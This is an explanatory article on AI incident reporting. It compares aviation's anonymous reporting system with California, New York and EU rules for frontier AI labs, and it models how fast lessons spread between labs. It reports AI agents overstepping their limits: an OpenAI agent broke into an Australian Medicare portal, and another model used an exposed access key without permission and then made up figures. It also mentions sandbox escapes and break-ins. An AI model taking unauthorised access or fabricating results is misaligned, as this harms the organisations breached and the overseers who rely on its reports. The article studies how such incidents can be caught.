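The average wait for the lesson is 1 divided by this rate. The table uses six labs that each encounter the fault once every five years, so r is 0.2 per year.

| Chance that a lesson gets through (q) | Lessons a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 5 years |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.3 years |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1 year |

The second lab learns from a fault at the first only if the first lab reports it, someone explains it, the explanation is passed on, and the second lab acts on it. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the probability that all four succeed, q, is about 0.41, and the average wait is 1.6 years. If the authority passes nothing on, q is zero and the average wait is five years, even if the reports are complete.

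The model assumes that all the labs are equally exposed to the fault, that they fail independently and that each always learns from its own failures. The research on mines and hospitals suggests that the last assumption is optimistic. Labs also build their systems differently, so a repair that works at one may be useless at another. Labs can also share a fault, as when Irregular's mistake affected tests of four labs' models. When a fault affects several labs at about the same time, none of them can warn the rest.

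Better reporting also doesn't delay the first failure. In this example, the first failure among the six labs comes after ten months on average, whatever the value of q. If that failure is a catastrophe, the lesson comes too late, and labs would have needed to find the fault earlier through testing or near misses.

### How pilots warn each other

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to TWA.

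The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots had little reason to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began to receive the reports instead. NASA does not regulate airlines and cannot punish a pilot. It still runs the programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, with FAA funding.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant fills out a form describing what happened, and writes their name and contact details on a detachable strip. At least two analysts read the report, and one of them may call the reporter to clarify something. NASA then stamps the date on the strip and returns it as proof that the person filed a report. The analysts also remove other identifying details, such as the name of the airline, before they add a report to a public database.

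The FAA promises not to use a report against the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the agency learns of a violation another way, it can still record it. But it waives the fine or suspension if the person sent NASA a report within ten days, the mistake was unintentional and did not show a lack of competence, and the person has had no other violation in the past five years.

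When analysts spot a hazard, such as a confusing chart, they alert whoever can correct it, which may be the FAA, an airport, an airline or a manufacturer. They also publish a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, in which crews from every airline can read about one another's mistakes. NASA cannot make anyone act on an alert. No one can say how many accidents the system has prevented, because it has covered the whole country since it began, which leaves no comparison group.

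NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year but warns that they can't show how often a problem occurs. Pilots have a stronger reason to file a report and claim immunity when they know that a controller noticed their mistake, so mistakes nobody saw may go unreported. Even so, one detailed report can be enough to show that a chart is confusing.

AI labs would find it harder than airlines to stay anonymous. Thousands of American airline flights take off every day, but only a few companies could have been running hundreds of agents that attacked a site hosting AI models. A neutral body could still describe the fault without giving the target, date or model. Governments would also have to decide whom to protect. They could shield engineers who report mistakes from punishment without excusing their companies from compensating the victims.

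### What AI developers have to report

California's frontier AI law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect a year later. Illinois has passed a similar law. In the European Union, the AI Act requires reports from developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it.

| | California | New York | European Union |
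|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls | Broadly as in California | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or violation of fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
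| **Deadline** | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Confidentiality** | Exempt from public records requests | Broadly as in California | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
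| **Publication of lessons** | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly report by the new office | No general duty to publish them |

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out California's reporting triggers and deadlines. The text of the law, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires only four things in a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer does not have to explain the cause or the fix, the two things another lab would most need to know.

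The European code also requires its signatories to analyse the root cause and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. European officials should therefore have better information for warning other developers, but they have no general duty to do so.

California's Office of Emergency Services will combine the incidents in its yearly report and remove the companies' names, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). NASA also removes names, but it publishes individual accounts. If California's report gives only a count, such as three losses of control, engineers at other labs will not know what to check. A lesson could also be up to a year old when it appears.

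#### How many reports there have been

The public doesn't know how many incidents developers have reported under these laws. At a hearing on 10 August, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether California's portal had received any reports. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services gave no number, but said that his agency was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI's incident had not met the threshold. California's first annual report should give some idea of the number. New York's reporting duty has not begun, and there is no public count for the European Union.

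The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and caused far less than the $1 billion in damage that California counts as catastrophic. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, even a reportable incident would have gone to the state and not necessarily to the public. Snow acknowledged that the state knew about that summer's incidents from voluntary disclosures. Bauer-Kahan thought those disclosures were probably more useful than anything the law would have produced.

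In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. The recommendations came out on 16 November. They would widen the duty and cut the usual deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The legislature, which returns on 7 December, would have to pass them into law.

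### Where the Medicare warning got stuck

A shorter deadline would have removed only part of the delay in a case that began on 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia). OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

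Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traces what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and messages released in parliament in November. The table adds a date from Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* to that article's timeline and uses Australian time.

| What was happening | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
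| OpenAI knew but had not told the agency | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| OpenAI's email lay unread in a public inbox | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| The agency checked the flaw before alerting Australia's cyber security centre | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| The news made its way to the prime minister's office | 15 to 19 September | About 4 days |

About two-thirds of the time between the breach and OpenAI's email passed before anyone at the company recorded the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery cannot shorten that delay, so better monitoring would have helped most. California's law would not have covered this incident, because nobody was hurt. If it had, its 15-day limit would have required OpenAI to write by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A 48-hour limit would have required it to write by 14 August.

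According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies have to explain a cause before they have found it. A company can avoid this by reporting in two stages. OpenAI could have sent a short notice in August saying that its agent had entered the portal and how to close the gap, then explained the agent's behaviour later.

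The government was also slow. OpenAI's email went to a public tip address that staff checked once a day and that often received hoaxes. The email offered a briefing, but Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that the agency did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Australia's own systems had also failed to detect the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why. Governments that want fast reports therefore need a contact who can recognise a real one and act on it.

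Other labs had to wait for Albanese's announcement on 24 September, six weeks after OpenAI recorded the breach. Earlier notice could have helped them because the agent was doing ordinary research, not a hacking test, and a lab that had searched only its cyber tests, as Anthropic did in July, could have missed similar behaviour elsewhere. In the model above, if every lesson from another lab arrives three months late, the average wait at q = 0.8 rises from 1 year to about 1.2 years.

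### Voluntary reports and public databases

OpenAI had seen a milder version of this behaviour before the Medicare breach. On 25 May it discovered that a model answering a question about earnings in a California county had found an exposed access key and used it without permission. When the model still could not get the figures, it made them up. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes this as one of six cases that OpenAI published in September under a new framework for reporting misalignment, partly to help other developers look for similar problems.

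These reports cover the kind of minor event that the laws leave out, and OpenAI now publishes some of them before it has fully fixed the behaviour, so other labs can start looking for the same behaviour straight away. But the county case took almost four months to appear, and OpenAI chooses which cases to publish; the Medicare breach was not among the six. Tom's Hardware explains that OpenAI puts cases affecting other organisations on a "Slow Track". Waiting to publish a flaw until it is repaired can be reasonable, but OpenAI could still warn other labs about an agent's behaviour without naming the website or the flaw.

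Public databases collect many more cases. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, and that a separate monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counted 435 in one month at the start of 2026. The two databases' counts are not comparable, and neither measures risk, because wider use of AI and more press coverage also raise the totals.

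The databases also have little of the information frontier labs most need. Kolt and colleagues point out that they concentrate on harm from systems already in use and do not track near misses. Marko Grobelnik, who represents Slovenia on digital policy at the European Commission, complained in February that the databases lack any analysis of causes, as Business Standard's *Global coordination, clear standards key as AI scales* (2026) reports. An engineer can't use them to find out why an agent escaped, although researchers can use them to identify trends such as the increase in deepfakes before elections.

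Better records of AI incidents would help because an AI system may behave differently when investigators rerun the same task. More than 400 people took part in a workshop on AI incidents held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in May. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that they discussed common formats for describing incidents and better ways to preserve evidence.

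### Whether governments should compel reports

The Frontier Model Forum argues that broad reporting duties could discourage companies from discussing near misses with one another. A regulator that requires companies to report every anomaly may also receive so many reports that its staff overlook the serious ones. If the definition of a reportable incident is vague, companies will interpret it differently, and officials won't be able to compare their reports.

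These are reasonable concerns, although the Forum speaks for companies that would have to file the reports. California's Office of Emergency Services argues the opposite on its reporting page, saying that some developers do not voluntarily provide consistent and sufficient information. Google's conduct supports this, since the company kept Gemini's break-ins from the public until a newspaper found out.

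Kolt and colleagues suggest a rule of reciprocity to discourage labs from keeping quiet while others share. Only developers that contribute safety information would receive it from others. They would share information about risks, incidents and safeguards with each other and with independent experts, but would give commercially sensitive details of how they build their models only to governments. Labs that stay out would miss warnings, however, and the public could suffer if one of them repeats a known mistake.

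In the learning model, suppose four of the six labs join a voluntary exchange and the probability that a lesson gets through, q, is 0.8. Members wait an average of about 1.5 years to learn a lesson, while labs outside the exchange wait five. If the law compels all six to take part but makes their reports less frank, q will fall. The four original members still learn faster than before as long as q stays above 0.48. Below that, they learn more slowly than before, though the two labs that had stayed out still learn faster.

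Aviation avoids much of this trade-off by using both approaches. Aircraft operators must immediately notify federal accident investigators of accidents and certain serious incidents, even some in which nobody is hurt, such as a fire in flight. Crews can voluntarily report lesser mistakes to NASA, with protection. The list of incidents that must be reported names specific events, so operators don't have to guess whether something could have become a disaster.

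A similar list for AI could include any case where a developer's agent gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. This criterion would be precise enough to meet most of the Forum's objections, and it would have covered the incidents involving Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. Failed attempts could still be left to protected voluntary reports.

Someone would still have to turn the reports into warnings. Under California's November recommendations, the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate after each emergency order to shut down a model, identify the lessons and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Such orders should be very rare, so labs would learn more if the office also did this for ordinary incident reports.
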